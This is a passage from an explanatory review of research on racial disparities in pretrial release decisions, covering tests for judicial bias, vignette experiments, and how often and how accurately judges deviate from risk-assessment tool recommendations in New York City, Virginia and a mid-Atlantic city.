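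One test for bias starts from a judge who releases defendants in order from safest to riskiest until reaching a cut-off. The last defendants released are the riskiest the judge is willing to release. If the last white defendants released commit more misconduct than the last Black defendants released, the judge accepted more risk from white defendants, which is racial bias. If the two rates are equal, the judge applied the same cut-off to both groups, and any remaining racial gap comes from statistical discrimination.

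Arnold and colleagues estimate that among people whom judges only just released, the misconduct rate was 65 percent for white defendants and 58 percent for Black defendants. The 7.4-point difference has a standard error of 3.8, so it is barely significant at the usual level. It also depends on a model of how judges form their predictions, whereas the 4.2-point gap does not. The evidence for unequal treatment is therefore much stronger than the evidence about its cause.

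In the same model, statistical discrimination appears to have two sources with opposite effects. Black defendants had a higher average misconduct risk, which led judges to release fewer of them. Judges' information about Black defendants was also about 30 percent less precise, which led judges to release more of them. When judges have less precise information about a defendant's risk, they rely more on the average, which was well below the cut-off for release.

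The researchers then simulated judges with these habits. Among equally risky defendants, white defendants were 4.7 points more likely to be released than Black defendants. When the simulated judges applied the same cut-off to both races, Black defendants were 0.6 to 4.2 points more likely to be released. When the judges also had equally good information about both races, white defendants were again more likely to be released, by 3.9 to 6.2 points, and only the difference in average risk caused this gap.

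In this test, "racial bias" includes more than hostility. Arnold and colleagues give the example of a judge who is harsher on people accused of possessing crack than on those accused of possessing powder cocaine. If the type of cocaine does not predict misconduct but Black defendants are more often accused of possessing crack, the judge in effect applies a stricter cut-off to Black defendants. A judge who counts old warrants twice could fail the test in the same way without considering race.

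### A dispute about what equal treatment means

Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Racial bias as a multi-stage, multi-actor problem*, argue against comparing people who would later behave in the same way. They would compare people who looked equally risky when the judge decided. In an invented example, a judge knows that some defendants have a 20 percent chance of misconduct and others a 60 percent chance, and releases everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. This judge treats equally risky people alike, but if one race has a larger share of its defendants in the second group, its members who would not have committed misconduct are detained more often.

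| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with a 20% risk, all released | 80 | 60 |
| Defendants with a 60% risk, all detained | 20 | 40 |
| People who would not commit misconduct | 72 | 64 |
| Released people who would not commit misconduct | 64 | 48 |
| Release rate among people who would not commit misconduct | 89% | 75% |

This judge treats Black defendants unfairly by Arnold and colleagues' standard, because a Black person who would do nothing wrong is less likely to be released than a white person who would do nothing wrong. Under Grossman and colleagues' standard, the judge treats everyone alike, because people with the same known risk get the same decision. Grossman and colleagues argue that their approach is closer to how courts have applied the law, since courts have allowed lenders, for example, to rank people by risk and set a cutoff.

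On this view, the part of New York's gap that comes from a stricter cut-off is discrimination, but the part that comes only from a difference in average risk is not. Someone who thinks a defendant should not be treated more harshly because other people missed court would count both parts as discrimination.

### What the New York test says about the score

The New York judges usually received a release recommendation based on a six-item checklist, but Arnold and colleagues did not compare the judges' decisions with those recommendations. The 4.2-point gap they found combines cases where judges followed the recommendation with cases where they deviated from it.

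The checklist could have produced some of the gap. It recommended release more often for white defendants, so a judge who always followed it would have released them more often too. Judges' deviations may have increased or reduced this difference, but the study cannot show which, or how judges would have behaved without the checklist. In principle, researchers could use the same method to measure unequal treatment in harsh deviations if they applied it only to defendants with a release recommendation.

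### Experiments that change only the person's race

An experiment can show whether race alone affects a decision, because the researchers write the cases and keep everything else the same. In *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias*, Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues (2023) gave 246 people who work on pretrial decisions one short case each. The participants included judges, magistrates, prosecutors and pretrial staff, according to *When Pretrial Risk Assessment Results and Release Recommendations Don’t Add Up* (2023), a Policy Research podcast in which two of the researchers explain the study.

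The case described a man accused of stealing from a pawn shop. The researchers randomly varied whether he was Black or white and whether his risk was low or high. They also varied the format of the risk, for example "10 percent" or "1 in 10," and whether they described it as the chance of success or of failure. Readers then chose between detention, release with conditions and release without conditions.

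Across the whole sample, only the risk level influenced readers' decisions. The presentation made no difference, and race had no clear effect on average. But readers were more likely to choose conditions for a high-risk man than for a low-risk man only if he was white. Most readers chose conditions for the Black man whether his risk was low or high.

A hypothetical example shows how these findings fit together. Suppose readers chose conditions for 45 percent of low-risk white men and 75 percent of high-risk white men, but for 60 percent of Black men at both levels. With equal numbers of men at each risk level, the average would be 60 percent for each race. But readers would choose conditions more often for low-risk Black men than for low-risk white men, and less often for high-risk Black men than for high-risk white men.

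Readers may have given the risk estimate less weight when the man was Black, perhaps because they doubted its accuracy. This could explain why they were cautious about the low-risk Black man but did not become stricter when his risk was high. Esthappan's interviews show that judges' concerns about the legitimacy of risk scores affect how they use them. A stereotype might explain the caution about the low-risk man, but not the lack of added strictness at high risk. Simple dislike would not produce this pattern, because it should make readers harsher toward Black men at both risk levels. However, Zottola and colleagues did not test readers' reasons, and they offer racial bias as one explanation.

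The result could also be partly due to chance. The experiment had 16 versions of the case, so only about 60 people read about each combination of race and risk level. Finding a significant effect for white men but not for Black men does not show that the two effects differ.

It is also unclear how well a written case represents a hearing. Readers never saw the man or heard from a prosecutor, and people who know they are in a study may be more careful about race than they are at work. But real first appearances often last only one to five minutes, so a judge may not know much more than the readers did. The choice of a theft case may matter more, because in New York City the gap between equally risky Black and white defendants was smallest for property offenses. An experiment with a violent charge might give a different result.

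Experiments with members of the public have found a different pattern from the one among court staff, who seemed to pay less attention to the risk score altogether. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) describes work by Green and Chen in which participants were more likely to raise their own estimate of a person's risk in response to a risk score if the person was Black.

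### Judges thinking aloud

Yacoby and colleagues also asked eight state judges, all from courts that use the Public Safety Assessment, to explain their reasoning as they decided invented cases. Each judge's cases included two defendants who were identical except for race and name, but the paper reports no results by race. In the study's main test, the judges did not change their decisions after learning how the tool's recommendation would change if one fact about the defendant were different.

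The judges' comments are relevant to whether they count some facts twice. Most looked first at the charge, then at the individual risk factors, and paid less attention to the score that combined them. One said, "I gave the risk assessment a glance," and added that the details were more interesting. Another mostly accepted scores of 1 or 6 but went back to the individual factors when the score was 3, 4 or 5.

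A judge who does this may count a missed court date twice, as some New York judges seem to. But the judges may not have described their reasoning accurately. Yacoby and colleagues note that people tend to underestimate how much an algorithm's advice affects them.

### Errors by the tool and by judges in Virginia

*An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells, 2023) covers 1,990 cases from Prince William County, Virginia, between 2016 and 2019. The state's risk tool recommended detention for 19 percent of Black defendants and 7 percent of white defendants, while judges detained 59 percent and 45 percent, respectively.

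These figures imply that judges often deviated toward detention. Even if they detained everyone the tool marked for detention, they must also have detained at least 50 percent of the Black defendants and at least 41 percent of the white defendants it recommended releasing.

The county's data did not show who missed court or had a new arrest, so the researchers treated the recommendation and the judge's decision as two imperfect signs of each person's potential for misconduct. They used a statistical model to estimate how often each sign was wrong. The model predicted misconduct from past missed court dates, unemployment, a history of drug abuse and past violent arrests. With this model, they estimated that about 18 percent of defendants would have committed misconduct.

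| Model's estimate | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended detention, among people who would have committed misconduct | 86% | 49% |
| Judge ordered detention, among people who would have committed misconduct | 89% | 77% |
| Judge ordered detention, among people who would not have committed misconduct | 51% | 40% |

If these estimates are right, judges wrongly detained about half of the Black defendants who would have come to court and stayed out of trouble, compared with two-fifths of the white defendants. The tool made very few errors of this kind. Its errors were mostly recommendations to release white defendants who would have committed misconduct.

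This evidence is much weaker than the New York study's, because the model uses no data on what released people did. It also assumes that race is unrelated to misconduct once the four facts are known, so anything else that differs by race and affects decisions shows up as a racial difference in errors. For example, the sample included both minor misdemeanors and firearm charges, but the current charge was not among the four facts. If more Black defendants faced firearm charges, judges' caution about guns would look like errors about Black defendants.

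Some of the model's results also look unstable. It estimates that judges detained every Black defendant who had a release recommendation and would have committed misconduct if released, but the standard error on the racial difference in that group is very large. The study supports the view that judges' harsh deviations in this county fell more heavily on Black defendants, but it cannot show why.

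### Decisions made before the case reaches the judge

A racial gap in judges' decisions may begin with prosecutors. Grossman and colleagues studied ten years of cases in one federal court, where a prosecutor decides at the first hearing whether to ask for detention. If the prosecutor does, and the case involves certain violent, drug or other serious charges, the judge must hold the defendant until a second hearing, usually within three business days.

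Hispanic defendants were less likely to be released after the first hearing than white defendants with similar risk. The researchers trace this mainly to prosecutors, who requested detention more often for Hispanic defendants, partly because of the rule about serious charges. The difference for Black defendants was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

Before the second hearing, a pretrial officer investigates the defendant and recommends release or detention. Officers recommended detention more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk, but the researchers found no such difference in judges' release decisions. Judges seem to have corrected for the officers' recommendations, perhaps because by then they knew more about each defendant. These were the officers' own recommendations, not risk scores, and federal courts differ from city courts.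 Still, this example shows that deviations can remove a racial difference as well as create one.

### Where the explanations overlap

The hardest explanations to tell apart are racial bias and judges giving extra weight to criminal records. If Black defendants have more warrants, a judge who overreacts to old warrants can look the same in the New York test as a judge who believes a racial stereotype. The statistical controls in the later New York study do not settle the question either.

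The pawn shop experiment avoids this problem because the man's record did not change with his race. If its result holds up, the weight court staff give to criminal records cannot fully explain how they use risk estimates. But the experiment does not show whether judges behave the same way in violent felony cases, where the racial gap in New York City is largest. The 9-point gap that remained there between defendants with similar records and charges could come from a stereotype, from the use of race as a stand-in for risk, or from something missing from the data, such as the prosecutor's request.

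## Do judges deviate more from detain recommendations than from release recommendations?

In one large mid-Atlantic city, judges went against 54 percent of the recommendations to detain but only 12 percent of the recommendations to release. Release recommendations were much more common, so judges still deviated toward detention more often than toward release. Judges in New York City's felony cases show the reverse pattern, often refusing release when the tool recommends it and rarely granting it when the tool recommends against it. The two cities differ in where the cut-off lies, what the tool predicts, and what counts as following a recommendation.

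### The mid-Atlantic city

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of being arrested again. It recommends detaining anyone who scores 6 for a new arrest, whatever the other score and however minor the charge. The tool recommended detention in about 16 percent of cases. For everyone else it recommends release, either without conditions (25 percent of cases), with phone check-ins (11 percent) or with in-person check-ins (48 percent).

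Judges usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report. Besides the scores and the recommendation, the report includes information the tool doesn't use, such as the defendant's race and a detailed description of the charges. A pretrial officer can also use the report to advise the judge against the tool's recommendation. Officers did this in about 8 percent of cases, nearly always to suggest detention.

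The recommendation to detain influenced judges. The release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the cut-off where the recommendation changes from release to detain, though part of the drop may be a reaction to the score judges see, which changes from 5 to 6 at the same point. Judges still released more than half of the people the tool marked for detention.

### A higher rate but a smaller number

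NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a short summary of the study, gives the two deviation rates without the number of cases behind them. A reader could easily conclude that judges in this city mostly deviate by letting people out. The counts in the September 2023 version of the study show that they don't:

| | Tool recommended release | Tool recommended detention | All cases |
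|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 31,992 | 5,863 | 37,855 |
| Deviations | 3,784 harsh | 3,142 lenient | 6,926 |
| Share of recommendations that judges went against | 12% | 54% | 18% |
| Deviations as a share of all cases | 10% | 8% | 18% |

Judges detained 6,505 people, 642 more than the tool recommended, because harsh deviations outnumbered lenient ones. For the two to balance, judges would have had to release about 65 percent of the people the tool recommended detaining.

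The two rates differ so much mostly because the two groups differ in size. Suppose a tool recommends detaining 16 of every 100 defendants. A judge also detains 16, but only 8 of them are people the tool would detain. The judge therefore releases 8 of the 16 people the tool would detain, a lenient deviation rate of 50 percent, and detains 8 of the 84 people the tool would release, a harsh deviation rate of just under 10 percent. These rates are close to the real ones, even though this judge is not particularly reluctant to follow detain recommendations.

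Some of the disagreement, but not all, comes from judges who are stricter or more lenient than the tool overall. Judges' release rates ranged from just above 70 percent to over 95 percent, while the tool recommended release in about 85 percent of cases. If half of the judges released 70 percent of defendants and half released 95 percent, always starting with the people the tool rated safest, lenient deviations would make up about 5 percent of cases and harsh ones about 7 percent. The actual figures were 8 and 10 percent, so judges must also have disagreed with the tool about who was risky.

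### Whom judges released against the recommendation

The tool's detain recommendations went mostly to people with long records, not to people accused of violence. About 90 percent of these people were already awaiting trial in another case when police arrested them. Only about 29 percent faced a charge involving violence against an adult, compared with about 53 percent of people with a release recommendation.

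A judge who looks mainly at the charge will therefore consider many of the tool's high-risk defendants less risky than their scores indicate. Release patterns partly support this. Among people with a detain recommendation and the same risk score, judges were about 14 percentage points more likely to release someone with a traffic charge than an otherwise similar person without one. Judges did not ignore records, though, and were about 18 points less likely to release someone who was on probation or parole.

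The written report also partly explains harsh deviations, because some of them were decisions to follow a pretrial officer's advice instead of the tool's. Officers had advised against the tool's recommendation in 31 percent of harsh deviations, but in only 6 percent of the cases where judges followed a release recommendation. These shares imply that, among people the tool would release, judges detained about 40 percent of those whom an officer would not release and about 9 percent of the others.

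### Does it count as release if the defendant has to pay?

Angelova and colleagues count defendants as released if they got out at any point before trial, including by paying money bail, and as detained if they could not pay. The researchers treat money bail this way because they think that setting a low amount is, in practice, a decision to release and setting a high amount is a decision to detain.

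This choice matters because 82 percent of the lenient deviations were releases on money bail. The tool never recommends money bail, and a judge who sets it for someone the tool recommends detaining may not expect the person to pay. About a third of the people counted as released in line with the recommendation also had to pay bail.

Treating money bail as a harsh decision instead, as Albright does for Kentucky, reverses the comparison between the two kinds of deviation. The figures in the second row are approximate because they are based on rounded shares from the study.

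| What counts as release | Judges went against a release recommendation | Judges went against a detain recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Getting out before trial, including by paying bail | 12% | 54% |
| Release without money bail | 40% | 9% |

The first row shows what happened to defendants, so it is more useful for understanding who was in jail. The judges' orders in the second row suggest that they were much less willing to release high-risk people than the 54 percent figure implies.

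It also makes the result easier to reconcile with Albright's theory that judges set money bail partly to avoid blame. If the theory is right, it would be surprising for judges to release most of the people a tool marked as dangerous. It is less surprising that they set bail for many of these people and that some paid it.

### New York City's felony cases

New York City's tool never recommends detention. In Goh and colleagues' study, 9 percent of people received its strictest recommendation, "not recommended" for release on recognizance. The table compares how often judges went against each recommendation.

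| Charge | Judges refused recommended release on recognizance | Judges granted release on recognizance against the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 70% | 4% |
| Nonviolent felony | 49% | 11% |
| Misdemeanor | 17% | 25% |

For felonies, judges deviated much more often from recommendations to release. For misdemeanors, they deviated somewhat more often from recommendations against release, but that rate is misleading because few people received such a recommendation. Of every 100 people charged with a misdemeanor, the tool recommended release on recognizance for 92, and judges refused it to about 16 of them. The tool recommended against it for at most 8, and judges granted it to no more than 2 of those.

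In violent felony cases, judges refused release on recognizance to about 24,300 people for whom the tool recommended it, and granted it against the tool's recommendation to at most about 400.

### Why the two cities differ

New York's cut-off is much more lenient than its judges. The tool recommended release on recognizance in 79 percent of violent felony cases, and judges granted it in only 25 percent. With a cut-off this lenient, the defendants who miss it have such poor scores that nearly every judge would also refuse them release on recognizance, so most disagreements are about people whom the tool would release. In the mid-Atlantic city, the tool recommended detention for 16 percent of defendants and judges detained 17 percent, so the two were about equally strict overall, and judges deviated in both directions.

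We can see the effect of judges' own standards within New York, because all five boroughs use the same tool and the same state law. These are the rates for nonviolent felonies:

| Borough | Judges refused recommended release on recognizance | Judges granted release on recognizance against the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Bronx | 28% | 33% |
| Brooklyn | 42% | 3–9% |
| Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island | 57–61% | 3–9% |

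Bronx judges were more lenient than judges in other boroughs whatever the tool recommended, and they were the only ones to deviate more often from recommendations against release than from recommendations for release. Bronx defendants may differ from those in other boroughs, but Bronx judges followed release recommendations more often even with statistical controls. In violent felony cases, however, they were about as strict as other judges.

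The tools also predict different things. New York's predicts only whether someone will come to court, so a judge worried about a violent charge gets no information about danger from it. The people it does not recommend for release have usually missed court before or have no stable address, and judges tend to hold these facts against defendants anyway. In the mid-Atlantic city, the detain recommendation depends on the predicted chance of any new arrest, even for a minor offense, so a judge can agree that another arrest is likely and still think jail is too harsh.

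Finally, it is easier to follow some recommendations than others:

| City | Judges follow a release recommendation if the person gets | Judges follow the strictest recommendation if the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic city | any release before trial, even on paid bail | detention until the case ends, even because of unpaid bail |
| New York City | release on recognizance only | supervised release, money bail or detention |

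Three of New York's four possible decisions match a recommendation against release on recognizance, and only one matches a recommendation for it. In the mid-Atlantic city, a wide range of decisions can match a release recommendation. Under New York's definition, harsh deviations there would have been far more common. The tool there recommended release without any conditions in about 25 percent of cases, but judges granted it in only about 8 percent, so at least two thirds of the people with this recommendation did not get it.

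Nobody has tried both tools, or both definitions, in the same court, so how much each explanation contributes is unknown. The definitions alone can reverse the result, as the money bail comparison shows. The overall rate at which judges follow a tool is even harder to interpret. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one trial in which judges followed the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations 70 percent of the time, but this figure doesn't show whether the other 30 percent of decisions were harsher or more lenient than the tool advised.

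### Are lenient deviations more common for white defendants?

There is very little evidence on this. No study appears to compare how often judges release Black and white defendants who have detain recommendations. Goh and colleagues break down their results by race only for release recommendations, and Kentucky had no detain recommendations.

The mid-Atlantic study comes closest, but it compares white defendants with all non-white defendants. It gives the white share of each group of cases, from which we can work out approximate deviation rates:

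| | White defendants | Non-white defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Judges released despite a detain recommendation | 54% | 53% |
| Judges detained despite a release recommendation | 10% | 13% |

Judges were about equally likely to make a lenient deviation for both groups. The study rounds its shares, so the true difference could be anywhere from zero to about 2 points. The difference in harsh deviations is about 3 points, and rounding can't explain it. In this city, then, the clear racial difference was in how often judges detained defendants against the recommendation.

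Angelova and colleagues also compared release rates for white and non-white defendants with the same risk score, holding constant their records, charges, housing and other facts in the written report. They did this separately for judges whose decisions were more accurate than the tool's and for the rest, who were the majority. Among defendants with a detain recommendation, the more accurate judges were 2.9 percentage points less likely to release white defendants than non-white ones, and the other judges were 1.8 points more likely to. Neither difference is statistically significant, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a gap of several points in either direction.

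None of these figures compare defendants with the same misconduct potential. They also count defendants who paid bail as released, so if a judge set higher bail for non-white defendants and they paid it, the table would not show the difference.

Hochstedler Webb and colleagues claim more broadly that when judges deviate from risk tools, their decisions more often favor white defendants and punish Black and Latino ones, citing Copp and colleagues (2022) and Bahl and colleagues (2023). The harsh deviations in the mid-Atlantic city and in New York fit this claim, but the lenient deviations in the mid-Atlantic city do not. Separating Black defendants from other non-white defendants might change the result for lenient deviations.

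## Are judges' deviations more accurate than the recommendations?

Most judges do not improve on the recommendations by deviating from them, at least in the one city where researchers have compared the two by how many released people miss court or get arrested again. Angelova and colleagues estimate that about 90 percent of judges in that mid-Atlantic city chose whom to release less accurately than the city's tool would have, and that most did no better than chance. The other 10 percent did better than the tool.

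Whether a racial gap in deviations is fair depends partly on whether the deviations are accurate. Suppose judges detain more Black defendants than white defendants against a release recommendation. If the judges have information the tool lacks, such as a credible threat to a victim, and that information predicts misconduct, the extra detentions may be justified. If the judges are only adding error, they are jailing people who would have come to court, and more of those people are Black.

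### Separating strictness from skill

A judge can get a low misconduct rate just by releasing very few people. To avoid mistaking strictness for skill, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 75 percent of defendants, they estimate what would have happened if the court had released the 75 percent whom the tool ranks safest. The measure is

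**difference = M(judge) − M(tool at the judge's release rate)**

where *M* is the share of released people who commit pretrial misconduct. A positive number means that the judge did worse than the tool. A judge who agrees with the tool's ranking but wants to release fewer people would score zero, no matter how many recommendations they reject.

Here is an example with two invented judges. The tool's rates are the study's own estimates.

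| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Share of defendants released | 75% | 95% |
| Misconduct rate among people the judge released | 14.0% | 14.2% |
| Tool's misconduct rate at the same release rate | 12.7% | 14.5% |
| Difference | +1.3 points | −0.3 points |

The strict judge has the lower misconduct rate but made worse choices than the tool. The lenient judge made slightly better ones.

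### Estimating what detained people would have done

Angelova and colleagues estimate how detained people would have behaved if released. They use the method that Arnold and colleagues used in New York, but apply it separately to people below each of several risk scores. The method works here because cases reach judges almost at random within the same kind of shift.

The tool predicts new arrests by adding up points on a scale from 0 to 30, which the court condenses to the 1-to-6 score. About 75 percent of defendants have 16 points or fewer. To find the tool's misconduct rate at a 75 percent release rate, the researchers need to know how many of these people would commit misconduct if the court released them all.

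For each of the 62 judges, the researchers calculate the share of these low scorers the judge released and the misconduct rate among those released. They then fit a straight line through the 62 results and extend it to the point where a judge releases every low scorer, which gives the 12.7 percent misconduct rate in the table. They don't have to extend the line far, because many judges release nearly all low scorers.

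The researchers repeat this for nine cut-offs to get the misconduct rate under the tool at release rates from 69 to 100 percent. They join the nine results with straight lines to estimate the tool's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.

This result depends mostly on the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Without it, the researchers could only assume the best or the worst about how every detained person would have behaved if released, and the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

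The last step is to correct for luck, which could considerably change the results of judges who decided only a few hundred cases. The correction raises the share of judges who did worse than the tool from 76 to 90 percent. The share rises because the typical judge is worse than the tool, and random variation made some judges who were worse than the tool look better than it.

### How much worse were the judges?

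An early draft and the 2023 working paper both estimate that judges' deviations raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points. Since about 16 percent of released people committed misconduct, judges could have cut the rate by roughly a seventh if they had followed the tool's ranking and released the same number of people.

The working paper also compares judges' decisions with releasing defendants at random, which would result in an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7 percent, the same as the rate for all defendants. The researchers estimate that 69 percent of judges had a higher misconduct rate than that among the defendants they released.

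There is no sign in these figures that judges as a group detained the riskier people. Judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and 15.9 percent of those released, or about 13 people, committed misconduct. If the court had released all 100, about 15 would have. The 17 detained people therefore account for fewer than two of the 15. That implies a misconduct rate of about 9 percent, lower than the rate among the people judges released. This estimate is very uncertain, and the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 20 percent.

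Releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate but slightly raise the number of people who commit misconduct, because more people would be free. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm detention does.

Judges' accuracy was fairly consistent over time. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge who was 1 point worse than another in the earlier half, after a correction for luck, was about 0.7 points worse in the later half.

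The study can estimate how many judges beat the tool, but not exactly which ones. The researchers compared 43 "weaker" judges, who were very likely to be worse than the tool, with the remaining 19 "stronger" judges. The stronger group is about 31 percent of the judges, more than the 10 percent estimated to beat the tool, so some of them probably did no better than it. On average, the weaker judges' misconduct rate was 3.5 points above the tool's, and the stronger judges' was 1.5 points below it.

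### Did the deviations widen the racial gap?

In the December 2022 draft, a court that followed the tool's ranking would have released white defendants substantially more often than non-white defendants with the same misconduct potential. About two-thirds of judges produced a larger gap than the tool would have at the same release rate, and about a third produced a smaller one.

The less accurate judges tended to widen the racial gap, while the more accurate judges narrowed it without closing it. If this is right, accuracy and racial fairness went together in this city, and a court would not have to choose between them.

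The evidence linking judges' racial gaps to their performance is mixed. In the working paper, judges were about 16 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group for each additional point in their racial gap, a statistically significant result. But the relationship disappeared when the researchers used each judge's exact difference from the tool instead of two groups, so it depends on how they divided the judges. The study also compares white defendants with all others, so it can't show whether the pattern is the same for Black defendants alone.

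More judges did worse than the tool among white defendants (92 percent) than among non-white defendants (80 percent). The gap was wider for the share of judges who did worse than a lottery, which was 86 percent among white defendants and 44 percent among non-white defendants.

A judge can look accurate within each racial group and still widen the gap between groups, because ranking people within a group is different from deciding how strict to be with the group as a whole. For example, a judge might be fairly good at telling which non-white defendants are risky, but detain non-white defendants at a lower level of risk than white defendants.

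### What the stronger judges did differently

The stronger judges deviated from the tool's recommendations about as often as the other judges, and the two groups' release rates were nearly identical at every risk score. Both groups also gave similar weight to the facts the tool counts, such as past arrests and probation.

To find the source of the difference, the researchers trained a model to imitate each group's release decisions using only those facts. They then estimated how each group would have done if its judges had always followed their usual habits.

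| Misconduct rate compared with the tool's | Stronger judges | Weaker judges |
|---|---|---|
| If they had followed their usual habits | +0.2 points | +0.7 points |
| Added by their case-by-case choices | −1.7 points | +2.8 points |
| Actual difference | −1.5 points | +3.5 points |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the case-by-case choices. Kleinberg and colleagues found that a model of New York judges' habits did better than the judges, and the same is true of the weaker judges here. The stronger judges did better than the model of their habits, which suggests that they noticed something useful that the tool doesn't include.

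Some of this contrast is probably due to luck. The researchers sorted the judges using the same cases they then used to compare them, so judges with a lucky run were more likely to end up in the stronger group. The consistency between earlier and later cases suggests that luck does not explain all of it.

The written report that judges see before the hearing gives some clues about what they noticed. Weaker judges were about 9 percentage points less likely to release a person with an out-of-state address than a similar person without one, compared with 3 points for stronger judges. According to the researchers, an out-of-state address does little to predict misconduct. Stronger judges were more cautious than weaker judges about charges of violence against an adult, which do help predict it. Weaker and stronger judges differed significantly on only these two facts and one other out of 21, and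 about one such difference would appear by chance.

Weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely than stronger judges to set money bail for people with the same risk score. Stronger judges were 9 points more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment and 13 points more likely to order supervision.

These results may not reflect skill alone, because the method assumes that a person's potential for misconduct is the same whichever judge hears the case. If treatment or supervision helps people come to court and stay out of trouble, the stronger judges may have had lower misconduct rates partly because they helped the people they released, not because they were better at choosing whom to release. Courts could still learn from that, but the lesson would be about how to help people after release.

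Angelova and colleagues also asked judges how much various facts matter when they decide whether to set money bail, and 28 of the 62 answered. Weaker judges said they put more weight on the defendant's race, while stronger judges said they put more on mental health, substance abuse and ability to pay. It's striking that any judge would report giving weight to race. With so few answers, though, a handful of judges could account for the difference between the groups.

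Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely than other judges to be in the stronger group. No other background characteristic clearly distinguished the groups, including experience on the bench, political party, race, sex, a law degree and past work as a prosecutor. The researchers suggest that police work trains people to decide quickly without considering alternatives, but they did not test this.

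### How judges react to an unrelated violent arrest

The clearest example of error involves a type of case that judges occasionally hear, in which police have arrested someone for a homicide or another very serious violent felony while that person was free before trial. Usually a different judge had released the person. The case is alarming, but it provides almost no information about the next defendant.

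Over the judges' next four shifts, release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points. The drop was largest in the second shift and had disappeared by the fourth. The kinds of defendants the judges saw did not change.

The release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by 0.7 points for white defendants, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. Harsh deviations rose by almost 11 points for non-white defendants but did not rise for white defendants.

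If the judges had become better at spotting danger, the people they still released should have committed less misconduct. The misconduct rate hardly changed, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a drop of a few points. Angelova and colleagues think that judges were overreacting to a vivid event, and that non-white defendants suffered most because judges associate them more closely with people arrested for serious violence. This explanation adds a stereotype to the availability bias that Sunstein proposed to explain judges' reactions to serious charges.

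Weaker judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points after such a case, while stronger judges' rates didn't fall. The difference between the two groups narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. The racial comparison includes all the judges, so it doesn't show directly that the weaker ones caused the racial difference.

Such arrests are rare and the reaction fades quickly, so they can explain only a small part of a lasting racial gap. But they show how judges who add error rather than information can detain more non-white defendants even when the defendants have not changed.

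### Is misconduct the judges' only aim?

The comparison is fair only if judges are trying to do what the tool does. The law in this city helps, because it lets judges consider facts about a defendant only if they bear on the risk of misconduct. But judges may care more about some kinds of misconduct than others, so the researchers repeated the analysis with different definitions:

| What counts as misconduct | Judges who did worse than the tool | Judges who did worse than a lottery |
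|---|---|---|
| A missed court date or a new arrest | 90% | 69% |
| A missed court date only | 76% | 20% |
| A new arrest only | 89% | 84% |
| A new arrest for violence only | 94% | 92% |
| Both, weighted by the estimated cost to society | 91% | 80% |

A special concern about violence doesn't justify the judges' deviations, because violence was the outcome they predicted worst. They were much better at predicting missed court dates, where most of them did better than the lottery.

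The results also change when the researchers analyze felonies separately. Among people charged with felonies, only 14 percent of judges did worse than a lottery, compared with 80 percent among everyone else. So many judges may have done worse than a lottery overall because they were stricter about felonies than the risk of misconduct justified. Such a judge might rank felony defendants sensibly but still detain many who were safer than the people released on minor charges. However, most judges did worse than the tool in both groups, so strictness about felonies can't explain the main result.

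Judges may also have aims that the law doesn't recognize. Some judges Esthappan interviewed, for example, thought the tool's advice was too harsh for a minor charge. By Angelova and colleagues' measure, releasing someone for that reason is an error if the person then misses court, though the judge might call it a reasonable decision about what a minor charge deserves.

Elections may also affect whether judges deviate. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges up for reelection became much more likely to follow detain recommendations just before the vote. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and defendants' misconduct barely changed. A defendant's risk doesn't depend on the date of an election, so some deviations must reflect pressures on the judge rather than predictions about the defendant.

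### Does the extrapolation hold?

Most judges do worse than the tool in every check the researchers tried. The share who do worse is 98 percent with a curve instead of a straight line. It is 87 to 90 percent when the line extends only as far as the most lenient judge and the researchers assume either the best or the worst about everyone that judge detained.

The evidence that most judges did worse than chance is much weaker than the evidence that most did worse than the tool. The main estimate is that 69 percent did worse than chance, but the margin of error is wide, from about 42 to 97 percent. The estimate rises to 92 percent with the curve and falls to 41 percent if the researchers don't adjust for the shift and time of each case.

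No check can remove the effect of unequal policing on arrest records. That effect could distort both the tool's scores and the measure of judges' accuracy, so a judge who correctly discounts a score because of it could look inaccurate.

### Would judges elsewhere do any better?

The judges in this city usually decided before the hearing, so they had little chance to learn anything that wasn't in the written report. Hearings rarely lasted as long as five minutes, the prosecutor was almost never there, and the defense lawyer said little. In a court where judges hear from both sides, their deviations might add more information, but they might also add more error.

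Judges might find it easier to improve on a poorly fitted tool than on this one, which was designed for the city's own defendants and which the city updated several times. It ranked people nearly as well as a more complex machine learning algorithm, which would have lowered misconduct by only another 0.4 points. The randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced different results for its tool.

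## Would Black defendants be detained less if judges followed the recommendations more?

Following the recommendations more closely would keep many Black defendants out of jail in places where the tool is much more lenient than the judges, such as New York City. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the tool was stricter than the judges, so following it more would have meant more money bail, often for people who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

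Following the recommendations can lower detention for Black defendants and still widen the racial gap, if it lowers detention more for white defendants. This happened with money bail in Kentucky.

### Judges who follow release recommendations often

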